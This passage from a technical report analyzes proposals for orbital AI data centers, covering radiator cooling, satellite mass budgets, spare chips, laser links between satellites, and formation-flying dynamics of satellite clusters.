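The heat pipes may be the harder part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose using them, and prefer passive parts because they are more reliable. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little fluid, which boils at the hot end, flows as vapor to the cold end, condenses and returns through a wick, so there is no pump to fail. But an ordinary satellite heat pipe carries very roughly 200 watts over a meter, or 40 watts over five meters. Moving 100 kW five meters from a single cabinet would take about 2,500 pipes.

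The heat could be moved to the radiator in two ways. One is a pumped loop, as on the ground, which would need a flow of about 2.4 kg of water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. The other is to split up the rack, since Google promised a rack's capacity and the chips don't have to sit in one cabinet. Each of the 16 trays produces about 6 kW of heat, which some 30 heat pipes, each a meter long, could carry away if the tray sat in the middle of its own patch of radiator.

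### Does vacuum make cooling impractical?

SatNews' *The “Physics Wall”* (2026) explains that cooling is difficult in space because a vacuum is a near-perfect insulator. Fans and flowing air are useless there, so all the heat must leave as infrared.

The serious objection to radiator sizes calculated from the Stefan-Boltzmann law is that radiators already in orbit shed less heat per square meter than those calculations assume. SpaceWar points out that the International Space Station sheds 70 kW from 422 square meters of radiator, or 166 watts per square meter, using pumped coolant and turning panels that astronauts assembled over thirteen years. At that rate, one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which draws about 120 kW, would need 723 square meters, compared with 154 in theory. A one-gigawatt data center would need about 6 square kilometers. On this argument, engineers should trust the measured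 number over the formula because real radiators carry plumbing and structure and cannot always point the right way. The station also has a crew to fix leaks, while a 100 kW satellite would have to shed more heat than the station does with nobody on board.

Li and colleagues studied telemetry from BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite that runs AI, and found that heat and energy limited how much of its computing capacity it could use. The consultancy BCG put the radiator for a 100 kW satellite at roughly 400 square meters, well over twice the estimate above.

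I think the comparison with the station is weaker than it looks, mainly because the station's radiators are colder. Its ammonia loops run close to freezing because they cool a cabin where people live. Warming the same radiators from 0 to 45 °C would raise their emission by 84%. With no other improvement, Google would then need about 330 square meters to reject 100 kW, which is less than the area of the solar panels. The 150 square meters calculated above is for a better radiator than the station's, but BCG's 400 could also be built.

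Radiator area cannot be a fundamental obstacle, because all the chips' heat starts as power from the solar panels, and the backs of those panels can radiate it away. Under the preprint's assumptions, each square meter of panel supplies 270 watts. If the chips' heat were spread evenly over the back of the panel, and the back were insulated from the hot cells in front, it would settle at about 8 °C, including the heat it absorbs from the Earth, which is colder than any chip needs.

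So the dispute should be about weight and reliability. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that passive panels of light carbon fiber could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, against about 13 for the station's radiators. Shedding 100 kW would therefore take 280 to 590 kg of the light panels, or 7,700 kg of radiators like the station's, which would probably make the idea unworkable. Forethought concedes that nobody has deployed such light radiators at the necessary scale, although prototype panels have shown the right material properties.

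The area calculation also leaves out several things that could go wrong:

- Pumps wear out. Google's cooling units on the ground have six pump modules, one of them a spare, and technicians can disconnect one while the rest keep running. A satellite can carry the spare but not the technician. If the flow stopped completely, 100 kW would heat half a ton of aluminum by about 13 °C a minute, so the chips would have to shut down almost at once.
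- A leak on the ground drips into a pan at the top of the rack, and staff refill the system. In orbit the coolant is gone. Debris can puncture a radiator, so a pumped one needs separate sections with valves. Heat pipes are better here, because a hole empties only one pipe.
- The radiator has to fold up inside the rocket and open afterwards. If coolant flows through it, every hinge needs a flexible hose or a rotating joint that will not leak for five years.
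- Chips have hot spots. Li and colleagues note that parts of a processor can overheat while the spacecraft's average temperature is safe. Gaalema and colleagues design for about 60 watts per square centimeter at the chip, some 600 times the load on a typical radiator, and the heat has to spread by that factor without losing much temperature.

Padilla and Iyengar expect that more powerful chips with sharper hot spots will require colder coolant and more of it. Colder coolant would require a larger radiator to shed the same heat, because a radiator emits less heat per square metre at lower temperatures.

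### The mass, part by part

The preprint's best case for satellite mass is the Starlink v2 mini. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took its mass as 575 kg and estimated its power at about 28 kW from the apparent size of its solar panels. At that ratio of 20.5 kg per kilowatt, a 100 kW satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons.

This ratio is probably too favorable. The 28 kW is what the panels could produce in full sunlight, and a communications satellite does not need to run that much electronics around the clock or carry the radiators to match. It also sends some of its power away as radio waves. The ratio is also doubtful because Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the solar array of the newer Starlink V3 yields 50 watts per kilogram. At that yield, the v2 mini's array would weigh 560 kg and leave 15 kg for the rest of the satellite, so either its panels are much lighter per watt or its power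 is below 28 kW.

The other satellites in the preprint are far heavier for the power they produce, at 37 kg per kilowatt for the first Starlink model, 188 for OneWeb and 430 for Iridium. They were built for other purposes, so they are a poor guide to a computing satellite, but they show how much the ratio depends on the design.

Adding up the parts gives a safer estimate. The light column below assumes good current technology and a satellite that pauses its chips in the Earth's shadow. The heavy column assumes older technology and chips that keep running in the shadow.

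| Part | Light | Heavy | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 850 kg | 2,650 kg | 127 kW at 150 W/kg; 159 kW at 60 W/kg |
| Radiator panels | 450 kg | 1,200 kg | 150 m² at 3 or 8 kg/m² |
| Pipes, pumps and coolant | 100 kg | 400 kg | Short passive pipes; pumped loop with spares |
| Chips, boards and cold plates | 400 kg | 1,000 kg | Stripped rack; lightly modified rack |
| Radiation shielding | 130 kg | 270 kg | 10 mm of aluminum over 10 m², half or none of it supplied by other parts |
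| Battery | 50 kg | 550 kg | Essential equipment only; full power in shadow |
| Power electronics | 100 kg | 300 kg | 1 or 3 kg per kW |
| Body, thrusters, steering, radios | 500 kg | 1,400 kg | About a fifth of the total |
| Total | 2.6 tons | 7.8 tons | |

Several of these inputs are guesses, particularly the last row and the weight of the boards. Much of a rack can stay on the ground. Makhija's list of rack parts includes rectifiers for alternating current, a battery backup unit, a drip pan and patch panels for optical fiber, none of which a satellite needs in that form. The heavy figure for the solar panels comes from the space station's newest arrays, which yield 61.5 watts per kilogram according to Gaalema and colleagues.

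A mass of about 4 tons, between the two columns, seems most likely. Wang and colleagues use 40 kg per kilowatt as a representative value, which gives exactly 4 tons. BCG is more optimistic. Its launch cost of $30 billion for a gigawatt, at $1,500 per kilogram, implies 20 kg per kilowatt, about the same as the v2 mini. It is hard to see how that mass could include BCG's own 400 square meters of radiator, unless the panels weigh very little.

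The results scale almost in proportion to power, so readers who prefer another figure for the rack can use the next table.

| Power of the rack | Solar panels | Radiator at 45 °C | Mass at 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (ordinary web servers) | 47 m² | 15 m² | 0.4 tons |
| 50 kW | 235 m² | 75 m² | 2 tons |
| 100 kW | 470 m² | 150 m² | 4 tons |
| 200 kW | 940 m² | 300 m² | 8 tons |

Even the smallest of these satellites would be bigger than the refrigerator-sized prototype, and a 100 kW satellite would be among the most powerful ever flown. Going from four chips to 64 also makes the 2029 mission look more ambitious than a reader might expect from the word "rack".

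### How large should one satellite be?

Google's design keeps each satellite small enough to launch whole and connects many of them by laser. The preprint does not fix the satellites' size, which would depend on economics and engineering. If all 81 satellites in its example carried an Ironwood rack, the cluster would draw about 8 MW and have 5,184 chips, a little over half as many as one of the 9,216-chip groups that Google builds on the ground.

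Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give three reasons against a single huge structure: people or robots would have to assemble it in orbit, it would be worse at dodging debris, and its frame would add mass. If the computers sit in the middle, the mass of the pipes and electrical cables also grows faster than the power, because a satellite with four times the power needs four times the radiator area and the heat has to travel about twice as far to reach it. However, every small satellite needs its own thrusters, radios and steering, and lasers must carry the data between satellites that cables carry in a data center. According to the preprint, satellites in a cluster could also block each other's radiators from cold space. At a distance of 100 meters, though, a neighbor with 500 square meters of panels covers at most about 0.4% of the sky.

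SpaceX has also proposed a satellite that would carry about one rack. Wang and colleagues report that it would supply 120 kW to its computers. According to IBM, the data center that SpaceX showed in March 2026 would be longer than the International Space Station, which measures 109 meters. If these are the same design, the solar panels could explain the length. Panels for 120 kW would cover about 565 square meters, so a strip of them 109 meters long would be about 5 meters wide.

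*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes much larger designs, of about 2 and 20 MW, with computers strung along a vertical cable. Gaalema and colleagues say the cable would be tens of kilometers long. The Earth pulls slightly harder on the lower end than on the upper, which keeps the cable taut and upright without fuel. Each node sheds about 2 kW through a water loop and a 2-by-3-meter radiator that weighs only 5 kg, so the 2 MW version would need about a thousand nodes. This design avoids the plumbing problem because no heat travels more than a few meters. But the cable would cross many of the altitudes that other satellites use, and a break would be a serious problem for other satellites in the orbit.

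Gaalema and colleagues go furthest in spreading out the heat, combining everything in a panel 1.7 meters square. Solar cells cover the front. Behind them are a vacuum gap, then a module of chips that uses 1 kW, then a vapor chamber, a flat heat pipe that serves as both the radiator and the frame for the cells. Because the radiator is as large as the solar panel, it can run at about 35 °C, with the silicon near 40 °C, and the design needs no pumps. They calculate that 16,000 panels, in a grid 20 meters by 2,200 meters, would supply 16 MW and weigh 150 tons, light enough for one SpaceX Starship launch. That is 9.4 kg per kilowatt, less than half the v2 mini's ratio and about a quarter of Wang and colleagues' figure.

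They also calculated that a group of 512 panels would run a large language model for 256 users at once, at 553 tokens per second each, and that the full satellite could hold 31 such groups. Neighboring panels would exchange data at 800 gigabits per second over half a meter of copper, so these links would not need lasers.

The low weight depends on parts that do not exist yet. The design uses custom versions of every component, including solar cells of silicon and perovskite (a cheap crystal that absorbs light very well), which have little record in orbit. It also makes no allowance for eclipses, although even at its altitude of 1,000 km the shadow lasts up to 13 minutes per orbit in the eclipse season. A panel this light stores very little heat. If its chips stopped in the shadow, the water in the vapor chamber would reach freezing point in about five minutes, so the design needs a battery,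 a heater or a fluid other than water. This is probably fixable, but the fix adds weight, and low weight is the design's main attraction.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google describe their present design as relatively conventional, with separate computers, radiators and solar panels. They predict that mass production will eventually favor combining these parts, as it did in smartphones. For a launch in early 2029, the conventional layout is more likely, because a company can buy solar wings and radiators from existing suppliers and a fault in one part would not make the rest unusable.

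### Spare chips instead of repair

Technicians can replace a failed TPU in a data center but not in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call redundant provisioning the simplest solution, which means launching more chips than the job needs and switching to a spare when one fails.

The number of spares depends on the failure rate, which Google has not published for TPUs in space. If chips fail independently and Google wants a 95% chance of having 64 good ones after five years, it needs seven spares at a failure rate of 1% a year, about 16 at 3%, and about 27 at 5%. Spares add less mass than chips in use because they can stay switched off and so need no extra solar panels or radiator. Sixteen spares on four more trays might add 100 to 250 kg. Google could instead launch 64 chips and accept the decline, which at 3% a year would leave about 55 after five years.

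Failures are not really independent, though, because four chips share a tray, and a blocked pipe or failed power converter could disable all of them. The spares should be on separate trays with separate cooling, or the same fault may disable both a chip and its replacement.

The wiring also makes chip failures harder to handle. The 64 chips in an Ironwood rack are connected as a 4×4×4 cube, and each chip exchanges data directly with its neighbors, so a dead chip leaves a gap in the network. On the ground, optical switches connect the racks, and the system can drop the failed part, bring in a spare from elsewhere in the building and restart the job from its last saved state, as ServeTheHome described for TPU 8t. A single satellite has no other racks to draw on, so it needs either a network that can put a spare in any position or software that tolerates gaps. Either would be a change from the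 hardware Google uses now.

Robots could repair a large station instead. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) compares replacing single parts with replacing whole nodes, and counts the equipment for isolating faults and swapping parts as extra mass per kilowatt. It also notes that an orbit with plenty of sunlight reduces maintenance, because it removes the need for many batteries that would wear out from constant charging and discharging.

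Repair also has limited value because computer chips become obsolete quickly. According to Scientific American, the chips in an orbital data center need replacing after five to six years, about the five-year life that the preprint assumes. By then a new satellite would do several times as much work on the same power, so the old one would hardly be worth running even if a robot had kept it in perfect order. Wang and colleagues cite replacement as an argument for clusters, since the operator can retire one satellite and add a better one while the others keep running.

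That works well with 81 satellites, where one failure removes about 1% of the capacity. If the 2029 flight has between three and ten satellites, losing one would remove between a tenth and a third, and Google has announced no second launch to replace it. Spares inside each satellite, for the pumps and power converters as well as the chips, therefore matter more on this mission than in the full cluster.

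## Flying close together and linking by laser

A satellite with one rack of TPUs can run most AI models by itself, but training a large model takes many racks working together. Google's 2025 design therefore depends on how quickly satellites can exchange data and how closely they can fly. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations, based on the previous section's illustrative satellite, which has 64 Ironwood chips, 100 kW of computing power, a mass of 4 tons and 470 square meters of solar panel.

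### Why ten terabits per second

In the simplest form of shared training, every satellite holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the data. After each step, the satellites average the corrections they computed, and none can start the next step until it receives the average. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two bytes per correction, each satellite has to send about 3.2 terabits per step.

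The 5,184 chips of an 81-satellite cluster might do the computing for one step in about a second (assuming eight million tokens per step and 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip). At 10 terabits per second (Tbps) the exchange takes a third of a second, and much of it can overlap with the computing. Commercial laser links between satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. The exchange takes 53 minutes at 1 Gbps, and even at 100 Gbps it takes 32 seconds, which would leave the chips idle about 97% of the time.

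The preprint gives "on the order of 10 Tbps" per link without deriving it, but a similar number can be calculated from the wiring of a TPU rack. Each face of the rack's 4×4×4 cube has 16 chips, which connect to the next rack. The preprint puts the speed of Google's chip-to-chip network at hundreds of gigabits per second per chip. At 600 Gbps per chip, one face needs 9.6 Tbps. Newer chips communicate faster, which may be why Google Research asked for "tens of terabits per second" in its blog post.

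Delay also matters, especially when a model is too big for one satellite and each token has to pass through several. Wang and colleagues compared satellites spaced evenly around an 800 km orbit with satellites in a 2 km formation. The evenly spaced satellites are about 4,900 km apart, so a single hop adds at least 16.4 milliseconds to every token. That limits one user to about 60 tokens per second, even before counting computing time. Across the 2 km formation, the delay is 6.7 microseconds, about the same as inside a data center.

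Satellites in a tight formation largely avoid interrupted links because they stay in view of each other all the way around the Earth. Li and colleagues object that training software is designed for a network that is always on and loses no data, whereas links in orbit come and go as satellites move. Their objection holds for satellites in different orbits.

A better reason to doubt the 10 Tbps requirement is that training methods are changing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite one such method, DiLoCo, as a way to tolerate network faults. In DiLoCo, separate groups of chips train on their own and combine results only once in several hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, a cluster with 100 Gbps links would lose about 6% of its time to communication. But each satellite must then hold the whole model plus the working data for training, about 16 bytes per parameter. With 192 gigabytes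 of memory per Ironwood chip, a rack holds about 12 terabytes, enough for a model of some 700 billion parameters. A larger model has to be split across satellites, which requires the fast links.

### The link budget

A link budget adds up the gains and losses of a signal between transmitter and receiver. For widely separated telescopes, the preprint uses the Friis formula:

*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ × *G*ₜ × *G*ᵣ × (*λ* / 4π*d*)² × *L*

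*P*ᵣ is the received power and *P*ₜ is the transmitted power. A commercial optical amplifier supplies the transmitted power of 5 watts. The wavelength *λ* is 1.55 micrometers, in the infrared band that fiber networks use, and *d* is the distance. *G*ₜ and *G*ᵣ describe how tightly the two telescopes concentrate light. For a 10 cm telescope with 80% efficiency, each is 105.1 decibels, or a factor of about 32 billion. *L* accounts for other losses and equals one half.

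At 5,000 km, a typical distance for today's links, the distance factor is 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸ and the received power is 1.6 microwatts. Most of the power is lost because the beam spreads by about 19 millionths of a radian. After 5,000 km, its radius is at least 95 meters, and a telescope with a radius of 5 cm collects less than a millionth of the light.

The data rate depends on how many photons the receiver needs for each bit. The preprint estimates about 196 for the dense signaling used in modern fiber equipment and 71 for switching the light on and off. With 1.6 microwatts of received light, the rates would be about 63 Gbps and 175 Gbps, respectively. Starlink's lasers run at about 100 Gbps over up to 5,400 km, so the formula gives realistic results.

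To reach 10 Tbps, Google would use the kind of equipment found in ground data centers. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many data streams through one telescope, each in a slightly different color of light. Standard transceivers carry 400 Gbps per color, so 24 of them give 9.6 Tbps. Packing the colors more tightly would fit 32 and give 12.8 Tbps. Each transceiver needs about 10 microwatts of received light, so 24 need 0.24 milliwatts, which is 150 times the power that arrives over a 5,000 km link.

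Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the satellites have to be about 12 times closer. According to the formula, the receiver gets just enough power at 407 km. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the limit at about 300 km, where the receiver gets almost twice what it needs.

Google Research wrote that the links need "thousands of times" the usual power, but the preprint's numbers for one beam work out to a few hundred times. The larger figure makes sense only for many beams at once.

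A single 10 Tbps link can span 300 km, so it does not require satellites to fly 100 meters apart, or even within a kilometer of each other. Flying that close shortens delays and makes room for more beams.

### Many beams through one telescope

The Friis formula stops working at short range, where the beam has hardly spread and the receiver can catch nearly all of it. The preprint then uses a formula for a beam that narrows slightly to a waist halfway between the satellites:

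distance = π × *a*² / *λ*

Here *a* is the radius of the beam at each telescope. With *a* = 5 cm, the distance is about 5 km. Halving the radius cuts the distance to a quarter, but four of the smaller beams fit in the space of the original, each carrying its own 24 colors. Total capacity is therefore inversely proportional to distance.

| Beams in a 10 cm aperture | Diameter of each | Greatest distance | Capacity | Allowed pointing error | Electricity at each end |
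|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 5 km | 9.6 Tbps | 1 microradian | 0.5 kW |
| 2 × 2 | 5 cm | 1.25 km | 38 Tbps | 2 microradians | 1.9 kW |
| 4 × 4 | 2.5 cm | 0.32 km | 154 Tbps | 4 microradians | 7.7 kW |

The distances, the beam sizes, and the first row's capacity and pointing error come from the preprint. The other figures are calculated from these, except that the figures for electricity also assume about 20 watts per transceiver. One microradian is the angle a 1 mm object covers at 1 km. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that commercial terminals already point that accurately over thousands of kilometers. Pointing errors matter less on short links because the same angular error moves the beam a shorter distance across the receiver.

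At these distances, a few milliwatts of light per beam would be enough, but electricity use may limit the number of beams. A satellite with the full 4 × 4 array aimed at each of four neighbors would use 31 kW for transceivers, almost a third as much as for its chips, and would need extra solar panels and radiators to power and cool them. With one beam per neighbor, it would use about 2 kW. Unless transceivers become much more efficient, an operator would probably run only a few of the available beams. Google has tested a single transceiver pair at short range on a laboratory bench, but not an array of beams.

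### The 81-satellite cluster

Satellites cannot simply park next to each other. One that is slightly higher orbits more slowly and falls behind, and one that is lower pulls ahead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from the Hill-Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe how a satellite moves as seen from a companion on a circular orbit:

*ẍ* − 2*nẏ* − 3*n*²*x* = 0

*ÿ* + 2*nẋ* = 0

*z̈* + *n*²*z* = 0

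Position is measured away from the Earth by *x*, along the direction of flight by *y* and sideways, out of the orbital plane, by *z*. One dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. The angular speed *n* is 0.00107 radians per second at an altitude of 650 km. A thruster or air drag would add a term on the right.

The term 3*n*²*x* pushes a satellite that is too high even higher, because gravity is weaker there and the centrifugal force is stronger. The terms with 2*n* turn upward motion into backward motion, as on a merry-go-round. The sideways equation is the same as a pendulum's, so a satellite that starts to one side swings back and forth once per orbit.

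If the two satellites take exactly the same time to go around the Earth, the first two equations have a closed solution:

*x* = *ρ* cos(*nt*), *y* = −2*ρ* sin(*nt*)

The satellite travels around its companion once per orbit, using no fuel, on an ellipse twice as long as it is high. Designers can choose the ellipse's size *ρ* and the satellite's starting point on it, but orbital dynamics fixes the 2-to-1 shape.

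Google's example cluster is a set of such ellipses around one central satellite, all in the same orbital plane. The outermost satellites move as far as 1 km ahead of and behind the central satellite, and 500 meters above and below it. The cluster has 81 satellites because a square grid with 100-meter spacing has 81 points within 500 meters of its central point. Stretching that grid to twice its length along the direction of flight gives the cluster.

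The motion looks simpler when seen against the stars instead of from the moving satellite. A neighbor with *ρ* = 100 meters circles a point 150 meters away twice per orbit, at a radius of 50 meters. The distance therefore swings between 100 and 200 meters, and the cluster's shape goes through two cycles per orbit, as described in the preprint. The direction to the neighbor wobbles by only about 20° either way, so on a satellite that keeps its panels toward the Sun, each laser terminal could serve the same neighbor without swinging all the way around.

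The Earth's equatorial bulge (the J2 effect) keeps the orbit sun-synchronous but also slightly distorts these ellipses. In a numerical simulation, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues changed the axis ratio from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. This reduced the velocity change needed to correct the drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the reference orbit. Over five years, a satellite at the edge would need 15 meters per second of correction, which would take about 4 kg of propellant for a 4-ton satellite with ion thrusters. The bulge also turns the whole pattern by about 3° a day, so the satellites would have to roll slowly about the direction of the Sun to keep their lasers aligned.

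### Holding the formation

Holding formation takes little propellant, but small orbital errors grow quickly. A satellite whose average height is wrong by one meter drifts 9 meters per orbit, or 139 meters a day, which is more than the distance to its neighbor. A speed error of one millimeter per second along the track causes twice as much drift. The satellites therefore have to measure their relative orbits to within a few centimeters and correct them often.

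Google's proposed controller would simulate the orbits of all the satellites, score how far the cluster strays from a good arrangement, and work backward through the simulation to find which changes to the thruster plan would improve the score. AI models are trained in the same way, and Google could use the same software for both. According to the preprint's supplement, any force missing from the model would appear as unexpected drift and use up propellant. Google has published only the approach, not a test of it on a cluster.

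Small formations have worked. In 2025, the European Space Agency's Proba-3 pair flew about 150 meters apart with millimeter precision, but only for hours at a time and on the high part of a very elongated orbit, where gravity differs little between the two satellites. No operator has flown dozens of satellites at this spacing.

Google called its layout illustrative and used a square grid mainly because it is easy to describe. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026) instead tilts the formation 60° out of the orbital plane, which turns the ellipses into circles. The satellites then rotate together at fixed distances from one another, and a hexagonal pattern fits 367 of them into the same 1 km radius with the same 100-meter minimum spacing. At 100 kW per satellite, the cluster would have 37 MW instead of 8 MW.

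This arrangement is clearly better for laser links, but Pénot and Balakrishnan's model leaves out Earth's equatorial bulge, which makes satellites on orbits with slightly different tilts precess at different rates. To stay in place, an edge satellite in their design could need a velocity change of roughly 40 meters per second a year, over ten times the figure for Google's flat cluster. Ion thrusters could provide this with about 50 kg of propellant per satellite over five years, but they would need to make near-constant corrections.

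They also studied how to link the satellites into a network. If each satellite connects only to its neighbors, traffic becomes congested in the middle of the cluster, so they assigned some satellites to work purely as switches, as in an ordinary data center. They found that the cluster has enough unobstructed laser paths for such a network. By their formula, though, a cluster of nearly 400 satellites with 12 links per switch could use only about 55% of its satellites for computing. Google may not need dedicated switch satellites for training, because TPU racks already pass most data between neighbors in a grid and its software is built around that pattern.

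### Rack-scale satellites at 100 meters

The preprint's orbital calculations treat satellites as points, but a satellite carrying a rack is large enough for its shape to matter. A square array of 470 square meters is 22 meters across, which leaves a gap of 78 meters between neighbors whose centers are 100 meters apart. Two long wings are easier to fold into a rocket, but the same area could then stretch 80 meters from tip to tip, and the gap would shrink to 20 meters whenever the wings of two neighbors lined up. Google would have to use compact arrays or spread the cluster out.

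Shading is a smaller problem in the flat cluster, because the Sun shines almost perpendicular to it. Pénot and Balakrishnan found no shading in Google's layout as long as each satellite fits within a radius of 50 meters. Their model keeps the Sun 8° from the perpendicular all year, but at the June solstice the real angle is 31° for a satellite that heads north at dusk, which lowers the limit to about 43 meters. Compact arrays fit easily within that limit, while long wings, with a radius of about 40 meters, barely fit.

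The tilted circular formation does much worse. The pair put its limit at 19 meters, but in June the Sun would shine almost exactly along the plane of the formation once per orbit, and the satellites would line up and shade one another. With compact 470-square-meter arrays, some shading could occur between April and early September. The pair also propose a three-dimensional cluster, but shading there starts at a radius of only 3 meters, so it does not suit satellites of this size at this spacing. Google's flat layout looks like the best of the three for rack-scale satellites, even though it holds the fewest satellites.

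#### Unequal drag

*Closed-form Optimal Propulsive-Differential Drag Control for Large Reconfigurations of Spacecraft Swarms* (2026) gives a satellite's deceleration from drag as ½*ρv*² × *CA*/*m*, where *ρ* is now air density, *v* the speed, *C* the drag coefficient, *A* the frontal area and *m* the mass. Drag disturbs a formation only when it differs between neighbors, but *Robust Closed-form Framework for Drag-Propulsive Control of Formation Flight* (2026) notes that it almost always does, even between identically built spacecraft.

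At 650 km, a 10% difference in drag amounts to only 0.2 meters per second a year. But the resulting position error grows with the square of time, so one satellite would drift about 70 meters relative to its neighbor in the first day, or several times that when the Sun is active. Such differences arise easily, since tilting a 470-square-meter panel by 1° exposes another 8 square meters to the air, about a fifth of the satellite's assumed frontal area.

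Google could use the same sensitivity to control the satellites' positions. *Closed-form Optimal Solutions for Propulsive-Differential Drag Control of Spacecraft Swarms* (2026) describes how a spacecraft can adjust its drag by turning, though turning cannot adjust the pull of the Earth's bulge. A 5° tilt would roughly double the drag, enough to shift a satellite hundreds of meters in a day, while reducing the sunlight it collects by only 0.4%. Published methods are not quite ready for this use, since the *Robust Closed-form Framework* ignores limits on how a spacecraft may turn, and a Suncatcher satellite has to keep its panels, radiators and lasers pointed at the same time.

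#### Failed thrusters and collisions

If a satellite's thrusters fail but it still holds its orientation, it stays on its ellipse for a while. With a 10% difference in drag, it would reach its neighbor's place after a little over a day, and with a 1% difference, after nearly four days, so the rest of the cluster has time to move away. If the satellite also starts to tumble, its panels catch far more air and the time falls to about four hours. A thruster stuck on would be the most urgent case. A large ion engine, which typically produces a quarter of a newton, would push a 4-ton satellite across the gap in under half an hour, and a 20-newton chemical thruster would do so in about three minutes. This is a good argument for weak thrusters and for onboard software that can react without waiting for commands from the ground.

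Neighboring satellites in the cluster move past each other at only 0.1 to 0.2 meters per second. A collision at that speed could tear a panel or break a laser terminal, but it would not shatter a satellite. Debris from outside the cluster is more dangerous because it can arrive at 15 km per second. If it shattered one satellite and the fragments spread evenly in all directions, about four of every thousand would hit each neighbor 100 meters away. A breakup that produced several thousand fragments would very likely damage every adjacent satellite.

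Choosing orbits carefully can prevent slow collisions. In a flat cluster, two satellites reach the same height twice per orbit, and at those moments only their distance along the track, which is the distance that drifts, keeps them apart. Giving each satellite a sideways swing that is widest when the heights match keeps a pair apart even if one drifts. This method, called eccentricity/inclination-vector separation, was first used for geostationary satellites that share a position over the equator, and engineers later extended it to near-circular orbits, according to the acknowledgments in *Unified Relative Orbital Element Framework for Eccentric Formation Flying* (2026).

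Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention such sideways motion as an option for passive safety, but their example does not include it. It would require satellites at the edge of a full-size cluster to make velocity corrections of roughly 10 to 25 meters per second a year, because of the same uneven precession that affects the tilted formation. With only a handful of satellites, the corrections would be under 5 meters per second a year.

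The circular formation offers no such protection. The sideways and height differences between its satellites peak together and reach zero together, so a satellite that drifts along the track can hit its neighbor. To avoid collisions, Pénot and Balakrishnan require a minimum distance between working satellites, but they do not analyze failures. The circular formation is the best arrangement for lasers, but it is worse than the flat cluster for both safety and shading.

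### Will the 2029 satellites form a cluster?

Neither Google nor Blue Origin has said that the 2029 satellites will fly close together or carry laser links. The Express Tribune reports that the satellites are meant to test solar-powered computing. That test needs only one satellite. EconoTimes reports that Jordan Charles, who runs Blue Origin's New Glenn program, spoke only of examining space-based computing and its potential to expand the space economy.

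Launching on one rocket makes a cluster possible. If the rocket releases the satellites at speeds that differ by half a meter per second, they drift apart by about 9 km per orbit, or about 900 km in a week. Bringing them back together takes only a few meters per second of delta-v if done slowly. Google could therefore test each satellite separately for weeks or months and gather them later. It must decide about lasers before launch, however, because the terminals have to be on board.

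Lasers and close flying are also separate choices. A sensible first step would be to put the satellites in single file on the same orbit, 5 km apart. Each would follow the one in front at a constant distance, so they wouldn't trace ellipses around each other or shade each other's solar panels. A one-meter error in altitude would take more than a month to close the gap. According to the preprint's link budget, each link could still carry 9.6 Tbps at this distance, with a delay of 17 microseconds. With commercial 100 Gbps terminals, the satellites could be hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart and still be used to test training methods that communicate rarely.

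Two satellites are enough to test a link, as Google plans to do in 2027. More satellites would allow other tests, such as passing data through a third satellite, rerouting around one that fails, and planning the movements of several at once. Nine would be particularly useful because they could form a 3-by-3 block that reproduces the surroundings of an inner satellite in the 81-satellite design, including all eight neighbors and the changing distances between them. However, the middle satellite would block the direct beams between opposite corners, and the block would provide little information about the edge of a full cluster, where the drift is strongest.

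Flying in formation would put expensive hardware at risk. If Google has no second rack-scale launch planned, it has good reason to collect results with the satellites flying separately first, and to bring them within 100 meters of each other only toward the end of the mission.

### What each satellite could do alone

A rack in orbit can still answer questions without links to other satellites. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one of the rack's 12 terabytes, which leaves plenty of room for the conversations in progress. Each satellite could also adapt a small model to a new task, or generate large amounts of text for training other models.

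Another possibility is to process images from other satellites, such as the Earth-observing ones that Planet runs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a satellite that collects 1 to 2 terabytes of pictures a day and sends them down by radio at 220 megabits per second. Sending them all would take 10 to 20 hours a day, far longer than the satellite spends in view of its ground stations. AI on board can discard the useless pictures first, and Li and colleagues note that the European Φ-sat-1 satellite has already done this with cloudy ones. But a camera satellite can do this with a small chip, and sending raw pictures to a rack on another satellite would need another fast link.

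A radio link could carry all the text a rack produces. At Gaalema and colleagues' figure of 0.21 joules per token, 100 kW would produce about 470,000 tokens per second, or 15 megabits per second at four bytes per token. If the satellite stored its output and had 90 minutes of contact a day with a polar ground station, it would need to send about 240 megabits per second, close to the rate of the radio in Wang and colleagues' example. This supports the preprint's claim that radio is good enough for a pilot project.

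Uploading large files is slower. A new one-terabyte model would need 10 hours of contact at 220 megabits per second, or about a week of passes. Li and colleagues describe SateLight, a system that transmits only the parts of an application that have changed. In tests on the BUPT-2 satellite, it cut the transmission time for updates by an average of 57%. The savings would be smaller for a newly trained model, because nearly every number in it would be different. Google could load its first models, and even a complete set of training text, before launch, since 60 terabytes fits on a few storage drives.

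Lasers would make the ground link about a thousand times faster. NASA's TBIRD mission sent data from low Earth orbit at 200 Gbps in 2023, the leading result according to the preprint. At that speed, a terabyte takes 40 seconds. But clouds block the beam, turbulent air distorts it, and the telescope on the ground has to follow a satellite that crosses the sky in minutes. An operator would need stations in several dry places so that one usually has a clear sky.

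Wang and colleagues propose a relay network in which a few gateway satellites in each cluster maintain the laser links to the communications satellites and distribute work to the rest of the cluster. Each cluster would need at least two gateways to survive the loss of one. A satellite flying alone has to carry its own equipment for these links or wait for its next pass over a ground station.

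## Ground tests of the chips and the laser link

The 2025 preprint relies mostly on calculations, but Google has tested two parts of its design on the ground. It exposed a TPU to a proton beam to measure the effects of radiation, and it sent data by laser across a laboratory bench. Figures below without a named source are this report's calculations.

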